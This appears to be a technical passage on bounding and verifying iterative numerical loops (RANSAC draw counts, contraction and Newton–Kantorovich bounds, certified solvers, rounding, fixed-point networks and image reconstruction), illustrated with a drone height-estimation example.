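Random sampling (RANSAC), the usual defence against false matches, repeatedly draws small random sets of matches instead of improving an estimate step by step. It is usually required to draw at least one set that contains only true matches.

Suppose a share *w* of the matches are true and each set has *k* matches. A set is entirely true with probability of about *wᵏ*. The chance that all of *N* independent sets contain a false match is (1 − *wᵏ*)ᴺ. For a success probability *p*, this must be at most 1 − *p*, and so

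*N* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *wᵏ*).

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tabulates the formula for sets of four and eight matches. Its numbers correspond to a success probability of 99%, and the same formula gives the column for the five-point problem:

| Share of true matches | Sets of 4 | Sets of 5 | Sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 70% | 17 | 26 | 78 |
| 50% | 72 | 146 | 1,177 |
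| 30% | 567 | 1,893 | 70,188 |

If each five-point set takes 0.1 ms to process, the loop needs about 15 ms when half the matches are correct and 189 ms when 30% are correct.

Fixing the number of draws limits the running time, but the result is only probably correct. At 30 frames a second, a 99% success rate means a failure every 3.3 seconds on average. If half the matches are true and failures are independent, reducing this to one failure an hour takes 366 draws per frame instead of 146.

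The software does not know the share of true matches, so it usually estimates it from the best solution so far and adjusts the number of draws as it goes. The loop therefore has no fixed bound unless a programmer adds a cap. If the cap is 146 draws and only 30% of the matches are true, the chance of drawing at least one entirely true set is about 30%.

The formula is also too optimistic when there are few matches. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, point out that each true match drawn leaves fewer true ones for the rest of the set. With *n* matches, the exact probability is

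*wn*/*n* × (*wn* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … , with *k* factors.

If 10 of 20 matches are true, a random set of five has a 1.6% chance of containing only true matches, about half of the 3.1% that the usual formula assumes. The formula gives 146 draws for a 99% chance of finding such a set, but the actual chance after 146 draws is 91%, and reaching 99% takes 282. The formula is an approximation from 1981, and Schönberger and colleagues found it in the vast majority of published variants and programs. With hundreds of matches, the approximation makes little difference unless very few are true. In a test of fitting ellipses to 100 points, 20% of them true, the exact formula led to 49% more iterations and raised an accuracy score by about 6%.

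Even a successful draw may not give an adequate pose. *USACv20* (2021) notes that the original stopping rule assumes true matches are free of noise. When every match is true but noisy, as in the simulations by Fan and colleagues, the rule requires only one draw, but the loop needs many more to find a well-conditioned set.

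## Proving a bound on the number of iterations

The bound of three Newton steps for the two marks came from an error formula that a loop for a full pose does not have. For that loop, engineers can try to prove that every step shrinks the distance between estimates by at least some fixed factor, or that it reduces some quantity by at least a fixed amount.

### The contraction bound

An update *T* is a contraction on a region if it keeps every estimate inside the region and there is a factor *q* below 1 such that

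distance from *T*(*x*) to *T*(*y*) ≤ *q* × distance from *x* to *y*

for any two estimates in the region. Suppose the first step, from *x*₀ to *x*₁ = *T*(*x*₀), has length *d*. The second step runs from *T*(*x*₀) to *T*(*x*₁), so its length is at most *qd*. The third step is at most *q*²*d* long, and so on. After *N* steps, the remaining error is at most the total length of all the steps still to come:

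*q*ᴺ*d* + *q*ᴺ⁺¹*d* + … = *q*ᴺ*d* / (1 − *q*).

If the first step is 1 m long and the error may be at most 0.001 m, the bound is 11 steps for *q* = 0.5 and 88 for *q* = 0.9. A contraction also has only one fixed point in its region, so the loop cannot converge to a wrong one there.

The drone's original rule, new *h* = *h* + 0.05 × (1000/*h* − *s*), has slope 1 − 50/*h*². With one unknown, *q* is the largest absolute value of the slope over the region. The slope lies between −1 and 1 only above 5 m, so attempting a proof would have exposed the fault that appeared at 4 m.

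Between 8 and 20 m, the slope is at most 0.875. If the true height and the first guess both lie in this range, all later estimates do too, and the first step is at most 3.75 m. The bound then gives 48 steps for an accuracy of 5 cm. The slowest case, a drone at 20 m with a first guess of 8 m, takes 36 steps. The bound is higher because it applies the factor 0.875 to every step, although the slope is that steep only at 20 m.

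The same reasoning gives a bound based on the latest step, which a program can calculate while it runs:

remaining error ≤ *q* / (1 − *q*) × length of the latest step.

For a drone at 100 m and estimates that rise from 80 m, *q* is 0.995 and the multiplier is 199. If the last correction is 5 cm, the bound on the error is therefore almost 10 m, close to the actual error of 9 m.

### The Newton–Kantorovich test

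Newton's method is often a contraction only near the solution, and an engineer who doesn't know the solution cannot tell how near. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a test that uses only the first guess and its surroundings. For an equation *F*(*h*) = 0, it needs three numbers:

- β, the size of 1/slope of *F* at the first guess;
- η, the length of the first Newton step;
- *K*, the fastest rate at which the slope changes anywhere within 2η of the first guess.

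If βηK ≤ 1/2, the equation has a solution within 2η of the first guess, and Newton's method converges to it. For the two marks, *F*(*h*) = 1000/*h* − *s*, its slope is −1000/*h*², and the slope changes at the rate 2000/*h*³. With *s* = 100, two first guesses give these results:

| Quantity | Start at 9 m | Start at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| η | 0.9 m | 7.5 m |
| Heights within 2η | 7.2 to 10.8 m | 0 to 30 m |
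| *K* | 5.36 | No finite value |
| βηK | 0.39 | No finite value |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The start at 15 m fails because 2000/*h*³ grows without limit as *h* approaches zero. Even with its value at 15 m, the product would be 1.0, twice the limit. Yet Newton's method converges from 15 m, so passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Only starts between about 8.9 and 11.1 m pass, while the basin of convergence extends from 0 to 20 m.

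A start that passes also gets an iteration bound. With *a* = βηK, the error after *N* steps is at most

(2*a*)^(2ᴺ) × η / (2ᴺ*a*).

From 9 m, this guarantees an accuracy of 5 cm after three steps, one more than the loop needs.

For a full pose, a matrix replaces the slope, and β measures the size of its inverse. A weak direction makes β large and usually lengthens the first step, so the test is hardest to pass in scenes with poor geometry. If the test fails, the engineer has no bound, though the loop may still converge.

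### How far Gauss–Newton theorems reach

The true curvature of the cost is *J*ᵀ*J* + *Q*, where *Q* is the sum of each mismatch multiplied by its second derivative, but Gauss–Newton uses only *J*ᵀ*J*. With one unknown, each step near the solution multiplies the error by roughly −*Q*/(*J*ᵀ*J*), so the loop is a contraction only if this ratio is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, use a standard local theorem of this kind to tune a classifier. The theorem assumes that *J* has full rank at the solution, so every direction is observable, and that a constant below 1 bounds the size of *Q*(*J*ᵀ*J*)⁻¹ at the estimates. The earlier problem with a minimum near 0.415 violates the second assumption, because *J*ᵀ*J* is 1.27 and *Q* is 7.64 there, a ratio of about 6. With that ratio, a start 0.005 above the minimum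 should land about 0.03 below it, and the first step did land at 0.383.

Although *Q* grows with the mismatch, random noise is fairly harmless. Feng and colleagues show that if the noise has zero mean, *Q* also averages to zero at the true pose. Errors from false matches need not cancel in this way, so they can make a convergent loop diverge.

Local theorems also require the first guess to be close enough to the solution, usually without specifying how close, so they give no iteration bound. In *Iterative Linearized Control*, Roulet, Srinivasa and colleagues (2019) obtain a worst-case bound for a version of Gauss–Newton that penalises long steps, which they developed for planning the movements of controlled systems. The bound limits the number of steps needed to reach a nearly stationary point, where a small move hardly changes the cost. The wrong resting poses that Colotti and colleagues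 found are also stationary points, so a loop could meet such a bound and still return the wrong pose.

### Quantities that have to fall

To prove only that a loop stops, programmers look for a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to every state of the program. The number never goes below zero and drops by at least one on every pass, so the loop can make no more passes than the starting value.

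Under the original rule, with the drone at 100 m and a first guess of 80 m, the estimates rise without overshooting, and the loop continues only while a correction is at least 5 cm. The number of 5 cm pieces that fit between the estimate and 100 m therefore falls with each pass, which makes it a ranking function. It starts at 400, so the loop stops after about 400 passes at most, compared with the actual 135. A ranking function doesn't show that the final estimate is accurate.

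The values must be whole numbers, or fall by at least some fixed amount on every pass. A quantity that halves on every pass, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Some loops are accurate when they stop. If the height is known to be between 1 and 101 m, a program can test the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the solution, and repeat. After ten halvings, the midpoint of the remaining range is within 5 cm of the solution, whatever the height. This method works well for one unknown, but with six, halving every range produces 64 boxes, and the program needs a reliable way to discard most of them.

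A Lyapunov-style argument uses a quantity that is zero only at the solution and shrinks by at least a fixed factor on every iteration. The number of reductions needed to reach the tolerance is then an upper bound on the number of iterations.

Wu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, prove a bound in this way for quadratic programs. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic cost while keeping the unknowns within linear limits. Many controllers solve one at every time step to plan the next few commands, a technique called model predictive control. Wu and colleagues treat the case in which each of the *n* unknowns simply has a lower and an upper limit. Their algorithm keeps track of a duality measure, which is positive until the algorithm reaches the best answer. Each iteration multiplies it by at most

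(1 − 0.2348/√(2*n*))².

After scaling the problem so that the measure starts at 1, they obtain the iteration bound

*N* = log(2*n*/ε) / (−2 log(1 − 0.2348/√(2*n*))), rounded up,

where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.000001, the bound is 117 iterations for 6 unknowns, 388 for 50 and 839 for 200. It contains nothing about the cost or the limits themselves, so it holds for every convex problem of that size. The method behind most commercial solvers of this type, Mehrotra's predictor-corrector algorithm, is faster in practice but has no such bound and diverges on some examples.

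The new algorithm ran five times as fast as an earlier one from *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* (2023), which always performs the same number of iterations. But the earlier algorithm can be the better choice for a hard deadline, because the engineer has to reserve time for the worst case. With 50 unknowns and the same tolerance, it takes 228 iterations, each with one system of linear equations to solve. The new one is certified to finish within 388 iterations with two systems each, or 776 systems in all, though it usually finishes much sooner.

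### Exact counts for a family of inputs

A bound that covers every problem of a given size can be far too high for the problems that arise on one vehicle. Several methods therefore analyse a solver on a stated family of inputs, such as every position and speed within given ranges. Capping the iterations doesn't replace this analysis. *EIQP* (2025) points out that proofs of a controller's safety assume the solver returns the best answer, but a capped solver may stop before finding it after a sudden disturbance, when it may need more iterations.

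Active-set solvers are suited to exact analysis. They keep a list of the limits they currently treat as binding, solve a system of linear equations for that list, and then add or remove one limit. In theory, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. In 2017 and 2019, Cimini and Bemporad published methods for finding the exact worst-case number of steps. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) brought methods for several solvers into one framework.

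Their analysis starts with the whole range of inputs and works out which limit the solver would add or remove first for each input. It divides the range into regions that share the same choice, then repeats this for every region until the solver finishes everywhere. The longest sequence gives the exact worst case. They compared the results with random tests that ran for as long as the analysis. These are the figures for a dual active-set method, which starts from the answer without any limits:

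| Control problem | Varying inputs | Unknowns | Limits | Exact worst case, steps | Worst case in random tests | Time for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.08 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 8 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 7.6 s |
| DC motor | 6 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 s |
| Nonlinear system, linearised | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 41 s |
| F-16 aircraft | 10 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 15 | 558 s |

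For the aircraft, random testing underestimated the worst case by nine steps. Arnström and Axehill confirmed the higher figures by taking an input from the worst region of each problem and running the solver on it. The aircraft problem also shows the method's limits, because the analysis divided the inputs into 93,064 regions for a problem with only five unknowns.

First-order methods take many steps that each require little computation. Each step is based on a gradient, and any value that exceeds its limit is clipped. Clipping is piecewise linear, like a ReLU, so *K* steps of the method have the same structure as a neural network with *K* layers. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park et al., 2024) uses this structure to find the worst case with a mixed-integer solver, which maximises the residual over the input, the starting point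 and all the intermediate estimates. The residual is the suitably scaled difference between the last two estimates, and it is zero at an exact solution.

They analysed three kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the method computes | What may vary | Steps analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | A signal with 15 or 20 components, most of them zero | The measurements | Up to 40 |
| Network flow | Flows along 63 links | Demand at 10 nodes | Up to 70 |
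| Quadcopter control | Commands over a horizon of 5 time steps | Two tilt angles and the altitude | Up to 50 |

For sparse coding, the exact approach gave worst-case residuals about a hundred times smaller than those from performance estimation, an established method that covers a much broader class of problems at once. It also showed that the worst-case residual in the network problem rises and falls as the number of steps increases, so a few extra steps can make the guarantee worse.

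The main limitation is computing time. The basic formulation could not handle more than 15 steps of sparse coding in two hours. Ranjan and colleagues reached 40 by narrowing the possible range of every intermediate value, using bound propagation and known convergence rates such as the contraction bound. Even then, they accepted any result within 5% of the true worst case.

### How far vision problems fit

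*A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n³) Time Complexity* (2025) lists computer vision among the many fields that use quadratic programs. However, the exact methods apply only if the matrix that defines the quadratic objective's curvature stays the same for the whole family of problems, and only the linear terms and the limits vary.

Some image processing meets this condition. For example, software that removes a known, fixed blur can use the same matrix for every photograph, with the pixel values appearing only in the linear term. The difficulty is that images are large. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 varying inputs, compared with at most 10 in the active-set tests and 20 in sparse coding.

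Pose refinement does not meet the condition. The predicted image positions depend on sines and cosines of the camera's angles and on division by depth, so the cost is not quadratic. Each Gauss–Newton step does minimise a quadratic approximation, but its matrix changes with the pose and the detected points.

The bound by Wu and colleagues holds even when the matrix changes. If a program limits every correction to, say, 10 cm and 2 degrees along each axis, then each step is a quadratic program with six unknowns, and 117 inner iterations are always enough at the tolerance used above. This bounds the time for one correction, but not the number of corrections. Without such limits, the program only has to solve one system of linear equations per step, which it can do directly in a fixed number of operations.

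The certified methods are therefore more useful at present for the controller that receives the pose than for the loop that computes it.

### Computer-checked convergence proofs

Mistakes like the one in the mean-shift proof are a good reason to have a program called a proof assistant check every step.

Tekriwal, Miller and Jeannin (2022), in *Formal verification of iterative convergence for numerical solutions of differential equations*, used the proof assistant Coq for loops of the form

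new *x* = *Sx* + *c*,

where *S* is a fixed matrix and *c* a fixed vector. Programs use such loops to solve large systems of linear equations. The theorem says that the loop converges from every start if and only if the spectral radius of *S*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Tekriwal and colleagues found that textbooks state many of the intermediate steps without a rigorous proof, and they had to supply the missing arguments.

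They also proved that the Gauss–Seidel method, which updates one unknown at a time, converges if the matrix of the system is symmetric and positive definite. The curvature matrix of a pose problem meets this condition if every direction is observable. The theorem applies to the linear equations inside one Gauss–Newton step, but not to the sequence of steps. For Newton's method, they mention Ioana Pasca's Coq proof of Kantorovich's theorem.

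The theorem about *S* gives no iteration bound. Suppose a loop with two unknowns turns the errors (*a*, *b*) into (0.5*a* + 100*b*, 0.5*b*). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the loop converges. But errors that start at (0, 1) become (100, 0.5) after one step, and the larger error does not fall below 1 until the twelfth step. The update is not a contraction in the ordinary distance, and a program that stopped after five steps would return a worse answer than its first guess.

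### What rounding does to a convergence theorem

The Coq proof is about exact real numbers. If rounding adds an error of at most δ to every step of a contraction, the error after a step is at most *q* times the previous error plus δ. The loop then no longer has to approach the solution itself. It is only certain to end up within about

δ / (1 − *q*).

For the original rule at 100 m, *q* is 0.995 and the multiplier is 200. Ordinary 32-bit numbers between 64 and 128 are about 0.0000076 apart, so rounding the stored height adds an error of at most half that, and the loop comes within 0.8 mm of the solution. Some small processors use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. These are 0.0625 apart in the same range, so the multiplier allows an error of 6.25 m. A loop that starts at 80 m stops at 94.1 m, because the next correction is less than half the spacing and rounding removes it. The computed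 correction is then exactly zero, which passes every test for small corrections. Newton's method is barely affected, because its *q* is almost zero near the solution.

A single large error does less damage. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) describes the Jacobi method, another loop for solving linear equations, as naturally self-stabilising. If a hardware fault corrupts the current estimate but not the matrix, the loop continues as if it had started from the corrupted value, and the number of extra steps grows only with the logarithm of the error. With *q* = 0.5, an error 1,000 times as large requires ten more steps. In a pose loop, the same fault could move the estimate out of the basin of convergence.

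Rounding can also change which branch a solver takes. An active-set solver may add a limit, remove it again because of a rounding error, and repeat this forever. Arnström and Axehill (2022), in *Lift, Partition, and Project*, extended their exact analysis to include such errors. They treat the rounding error as an extra input, divide the enlarged range into regions, and then discard the extra input so that the analysis stays manageable. For an inverted pendulum with a limit of 15 steps, they found these worst cases:

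| Tolerance of the stopping test | No rounding error | Errors up to 0.0001 | Errors up to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 8 | Limit reached | Limit reached |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 9 | Limit reached |
| 0.001 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

A certificate that the solver finishes in at most eight steps in exact arithmetic can therefore fail to hold on a low-precision processor. In these tests, the solver always finished when the tolerance was at least as large as the rounding error. The result also depends on the assumed size of the error, which engineers have to establish for their own solver and hardware.

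### A proof that covers the floating-point code

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) connects a convergence proof to a program that runs on ordinary processors. The program's loop calculates the probability that a system with random behaviour eventually reaches a certain state, such as one where a file has been transmitted successfully.

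The usual method, value iteration, starts from zero and stops when two successive estimates are close. This test is unsound. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.0001 in each round, fails with probability 0.0001, and otherwise tries again. By symmetry, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. The update is

new *v* = 0.0001 + 0.9998*v*.

The first step changes the estimate only from 0 to 0.0001, so a loop that stops when the change is below 0.001 returns 0.0001 instead of 0.5.

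Interval iteration runs the same update from two starting points, one known to be too low and the other too high. The update preserves order, so the true value always stays between the two estimates, and the loop stops when they are close enough. In the example, starting from 0 and 1, narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes about 34,500 steps, which is slow but gives a correct answer. In general, the system needs some preprocessing first, because otherwise the two estimates may converge to different values.

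Kohlen and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They then refined the abstract description step by step into code for LLVM, a widely used compiler system, proving at each step that the new version still met the specification. The code always rounds the lower estimate down and the upper estimate up, so the true value stays between them, though the gap may become slightly wider.

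The verified program ran about as fast as leading tools. Problems in related work justified checking the code as well as the mathematics. The published pseudocode for another sound method had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models, and a hand-written implementation of interval iteration for a related problem never finished on some inputs.

The drone's original rule also preserves order above about 7.1 m. With the drone at 100 m, a program could run the rule from starting estimates of 80 m and 120 m and stop when the two results are within 10 cm of each other. Their midpoint would be within 5 cm of the solution. Pose updates with six unknowns generally do not preserve order, so the method does not directly apply to them.

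### Checking the returned answer

Engineers can have the program test each answer before the controller uses it, instead of proving in advance that the loop always succeeds. The test doesn't depend on how the loop found the answer, so it can also catch programming errors, rounding problems and bad first guesses. Only the test then needs a proof, and the test is usually much shorter than the loop.

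For convex problems such as quadratic programs, the residual that Ranjan and colleagues study is a test that takes little computation. The program performs one more update and measures how far the estimate moves. If the update is a contraction with a known contraction factor *q*, dividing this distance by 1 − *q* gives an upper bound on the error.

For Newton-type loops, the program can apply the Newton–Kantorovich test to the final estimate instead of the first guess. The loop that stopped at 90.9 m when the drone was at 100 m passes the test with η = 8.27 m, but this guarantees only that a solution lies within 16.5 m, so the program can detect that the answer isn't yet good enough. Two more Newton steps lead to 99.99 m and reduce the guaranteed distance to 1.4 cm. The false answer of 0 m, which passed every test for small corrections, fails this one because 1000/*h* is undefined at zero.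 For a full pose, the test takes roughly as much computation as one more iteration if engineers have calculated a bound on *K* beforehand.

Passing this test proves that a fixed point is nearby, but not that it is the right one. A program can detect some wrong answers by checking the remaining mismatch. When the drone matched five runway lights to the wrong places on its map, four ended up 2 m from the nearest map light and the fifth 8 m, so a program that allows at most half a metre would reject the alignment. If all the lights fitted the wrong part of a longer, evenly spaced row, the program would accept the alignment, and it could detect the error only with other information, such as a satellite position.

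Testing the estimate also takes time. If the loop and the test share 20 ms and the test needs 2 ms, the loop has to stop after 18 ms. When an estimate fails, the loop seldom has time for another attempt before the next frame. A run-time test can stop the controller from using a failed estimate, but only a proof about the loop can guarantee that an acceptable one will be ready.

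## How convergence and stability depend on each other

An iteration bound limits how many steps a loop takes on one image. On a vehicle, the loop must also return nearly the same answer for the next, slightly different image. For a contraction, the factor *q* limits both the number of steps and how much the answer changes when the image changes.

### One factor for speed and sensitivity

Write *T*(*x*, *u*) for the result of updating the estimate *x* with the image *u*. Suppose that, for a fixed image, *T* is a contraction with factor *q*. Suppose also that, for a fixed estimate, changing the image by a distance *d* moves the result by at most *Ld*. Let *x* be the fixed point for image *u* and *y* the fixed point for image *v*, with *u* and *v* a distance *d* apart. The update leaves both fixed points where they are, so the distance between *x* and *y* is also the distance between *T*(*x*,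 *u*) and *T*(*y*, *v*). Changing the estimate first and then the image gives

distance from *x* to *y* ≤ *q* × distance from *x* to *y* + *Ld*,

and so

distance from *x* to *y* ≤ *Ld* / (1 − *q*).

With *L* = 1, the fixed point moves by at most 2 units per unit of image change if *q* is 0.5, and by at most 10 if *q* is 0.9. In the earlier example, the same two values of *q* gave bounds of 11 and 88 steps.

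But a faster loop is not always less sensitive, because *L* can change along with *q*. The drone's original rule moves the guess by 5 cm per pixel of mismatch, so *L* is 0.05. Near a height *h* above about 7 m, 1 − *q* is 50/*h*², so the ratio *L*/(1 − *q*) is *h*²/1000, which is the slope of the height formula. That is 0.1 m per pixel at 10 m and 10 m per pixel at 100 m. Doubling the correction to 10 cm per pixel at 100 m doubles both *L* and 1 − *q*, so the loop converges about twice as fast but its answer is just as sensitive. Newton's method has a *q* of almost zero near the solution and an *L* of *h*²/1000, which gives the same ratio. The ratio is the same because it is the condition number of the height problem.

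### Nearly equal images outside a contraction

The derivation requires the same *q* for every estimate the loop can visit. Newton's method meets this condition near the solution but not near the edge of its basin of convergence. Suppose it starts at 19 m and runs until the relative error is at most 0.001:

| Measured separation | Exact height | Initial relative error | Steps needed | Estimate after 7 steps |
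|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 10.00 m | −0.9 | 7 | 10.00 m |
| 105 pixels | 9.52 m | −0.995 | 11 | 4.51 m |
| 106 pixels | 9.43 m | −1.014 | Diverges | −46.5 m |

Starting from 19 m, the loop finds the correct height at a separation of 105 pixels but fails to converge at 106, although the exact height falls by only 9 cm. Each step squares the relative error, and the 19 m start is outside the basin of convergence once the separation exceeds 105.3 pixels. Just below that limit, the loop still converges but needs many more steps.

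A test at 100 pixels would reveal neither problem, but the earlier bound of three steps, for first guesses within 50% of the true height, rules out both.

### What the stopping rule adds

The continuity proofs for programs showed that a loop's output can jump when two nearly equal images pass its stopping test at different steps. Suppose Newton's method starts at 11 m and stops when the relative error is at most 1%. At 99.9 pixels, the loop stops after one step and returns 9.912 m. At 100.1 pixels, the relative error after one step is 1.02%, so the loop takes a second step and returns 9.989 m. The output rises by 7.7 cm even though the exact height falls by 2 cm.

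If the stopping test guarantees an error of at most τ, the outputs for two images differ by at most

*Ld* / (1 − *q*) + 2τ.

A stricter test makes the jumps smaller but takes more steps. A fixed number of steps removes these jumps altogether, provided each step is continuous. From the same first guess, the outputs after *N* steps differ by at most

*L*(1 + *q* + … + *q*ᴺ⁻¹)*d* = *L*(1 − *q*ᴺ)*d* / (1 − *q*).

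With *L* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the result after five steps can change by at most 4.1 units per unit of image change, compared with 10 for the fixed point. But up to 59% of the initial error remains.

A loop that stops early can therefore be more stable than its fixed point but less accurate. With the drone at 100 m, the original rule returned 85 m after 50 corrections. That estimate changes by only about 2.1 m per pixel, while the exact height changes by 10 m. The extra stability comes from the first guess, which does not depend on the image. An engineer who measures only how much the output changes could mistake a loop that has not converged for a robust one.

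### Loops fed by a stream of images

A tracker can save time by making only a few corrections per frame and starting each new frame from the latest estimate. The fixed point then moves before the corrections reach it, so the usual definition of convergence no longer applies.

Bickson, Hoch and colleagues (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Numerical Iterative Computation*, proposed a definition for changing inputs. They studied networks of sensors that calibrate one another by repeatedly solving linear equations while their readings change. A sequence of inputs is δ-bounded around *v* if no reading ever differs from its value in *v* by more than δ. The loop converges if, from any starting state, its distance from the solution for *v* stays within a limit that depends on δ, the starting state and the number of steps. In the notation used here, they prove that the error after *N* steps is at most

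δ*L* / (1 − *q*) + *q*ᴺ × initial error.

The second term fades, while the first remains for as long as the readings keep changing. Bickson and colleagues simulated two networks of 100 sensors:

| Network | *L* | *q* | Steps to cut the initial error to a thousandth | Lasting error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in a ring | 0.33 | 0.66 | 17 | about 0.97δ |
| Sensors scattered at random | 0.02 | 0.97 | 227 | about 0.67δ |

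The last two columns follow from the bound. The scattered network converges far more slowly but has the smaller limit on its lasting error, because its *L* is so small.

Random noise usually does less harm than the bound allows. Bickson and colleagues also give a formula for the spread of the output under Gaussian noise, but their derivation treats the noise as the same at every step. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, much of it cancels, so a slow loop can smooth it out. With one unknown, *L* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the output then varies 2.3 times as much as the input, not 10 times.

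It also lags behind a moving vehicle. If the true height changes by *m* between frames and the loop makes one correction per frame, the lag can grow to

*qm* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose the drone descends at 3 m/s, or 10 cm per frame. The original rule's estimate then lags by about 10 cm near a height of 10 m, where *q* is 0.5, and by about 70 cm near 20 m, where *q* is 0.875. During a descent, this lag means the drone is closer to the ground than the controller's height estimate indicates. Ten corrections per frame would cut the lag near 20 m to less than 4 cm.

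### Networks defined by a fixed point

A deep equilibrium network is a neural network that applies the same layer repeatedly until its internal values stop changing, which is called a fixed point, and then computes its answer from those values. In general, such a network may have several fixed points for an input, or none. A monotone version, called a monDEQ, restricts the weights so that every input has exactly one fixed point, and suitable solvers are guaranteed to converge to it.

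Ordinary bound propagation follows a fixed number of layers, but this loop has no fixed length. Standard program analysis collects every state such a loop might pass through, including early estimates far from the answer. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) bounds only the final states, for all inputs in a set at once. Abstract interpretation analyses a program using sets of values instead of single values. The paper's tool, Craft, passes a set of possible states through the update. If the new set lies inside the old one, it contains the fixed point for every allowed input.

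The example with two marks shows why this works. If the separation is between 99 and 101 pixels and the starting heights range from 9.5 to 10.5 m, one pass of the original rule gives heights between 9.71 and 10.31 m, which are inside the starting range. Later estimates therefore stay in that range, and because the loop is known to converge, all its fixed points are there too. Further passes narrow the range towards 9.90 to 10.10 m, which is the exact range of the fixed points.

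The test needs fairly precise arithmetic. The rule adds *h* to 50/*h* and subtracts 0.05*s*. Simple intervals bound these terms separately, which gives a range of 9.21 to 10.81 m. This is wider than the starting range, so the test fails. Craft avoids much of this loss of precision by using sets that record how values vary together. When Müller and colleagues replaced these sets with simple intervals, Craft could not prove any image robust.

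They tested it on the first 100 images from two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every pixel could change by up to 0.05 of the brightness range for the digits and by 2 of 255 levels for the photographs:

| Network | Internal values | Correct | Robust under attack | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17 s |
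| Digits, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 16 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22 s |
| Photographs, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 17 s |
| Photographs, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41 s |

On the smallest network, Craft proved 36 images robust. The best earlier method proved 18, took 196 seconds per image, and could not handle more than 87 internal values. Craft found a set containing all the fixed points for every image, so the unproved cases come from bounds that were too loose or from images that are not robust. These networks are still tiny compared with a practical detector.

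The bound *L*/(1 − *q*) is sometimes enough by itself to prove that a label is stable. Müller and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of two internal values, for which *q* is about 0.51 and *L* about 0.14. With these constants, the bound guarantees that the network's label stays the same when both inputs change by up to 0.05. But on the larger networks, methods based on a single Lipschitz constant certified far fewer images than Craft did.

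The proofs apply to exact fixed points, but a solver stops at values that only approximate them. For a loop that computes 1/√*x*, Müller and colleagues account for this difference by bounding the effect of the stopping test. With *x* between 16 and 20, Craft computes bounds of 3.983 and 4.493 for the square root, and allowing for early stopping widens them only to 3.982 and 4.495. A deployed network needs the same allowance because a score close to the decision boundary could change sign in the last few steps.

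### Image reconstruction

Researchers who reconstruct images from blurred, noisy or incomplete measurements have studied stability and convergence together. A popular approach, plug-and-play, alternates between moving the current image closer to the measured data and passing it through a denoiser, usually a neural network trained to remove noise. According to the review *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025), proving that the images converge to a unique fixed point essentially comes down to proving that the combined update is a contraction. This also gives a rate of convergence. *On the Schur Stability of Some Image Reconstruction Operators* (2025) describes an earlier proof that established convergence without a rate, which became available only when later work showed that the update was contractive.

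Ordinary denoisers are trained for a single pass, and applying them repeatedly can make an image worse. *Viscosity Stabilized Plug-and-Play Reconstruction* (Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury, 2025) reports that, with several kinds of network, image quality often improves at first and then deteriorates. Stopping when quality is highest would help, but the usual quality score requires the true image, which nobody has in practice.

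Their remedy is to average the unreliable update with a contractive one. If the first multiplies distances by at most 1.1 and the second by at most 0.8, an equal mixture multiplies them by at most 0.95, so it is a contraction. Their method adapts the weights, and the contractive part increasingly damps later steps. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Deep Reconstruction Operators with Contractive Anchoring* (Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury, 2026), adds trainable contractive operators and reports no collapses across several algorithms, denoisers and imaging tasks.

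Another option is to make the denoiser itself a contraction. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026) builds one from 30 layers and calculates the exact Lipschitz constant of each convolution, because the common shortcut only approximates it. In the paper's examples, mild JPEG compression noticeably degrades the output of Restormer, a strong unconstrained network, but not the contractive denoiser's. It reports that the contractive denoiser clearly outperforms earlier provable designs but still trails the best unconstrained networks.

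Their stability claim is that a change in the input causes no larger change in the output. The proof for each layer does not quite establish this, because it holds the noisy image *y* fixed. Each layer first computes (1 − *a*)*x* + *ay*, where *x* is the running estimate, so a change in *y* adds to the change in the estimate at every layer. With *a* = 0.1 and the largest scaling the proof allows, a layer multiplies a change in *x* by at most *q*, which is close to 1, and a change in *y* by at most *L*, which is about 0.11. Over 30 layers, the bound on the change in the output is about 4.3 times the change in the noisy image. The true figure may be much lower, but contraction in the estimate does not by itself limit sensitivity to the image.

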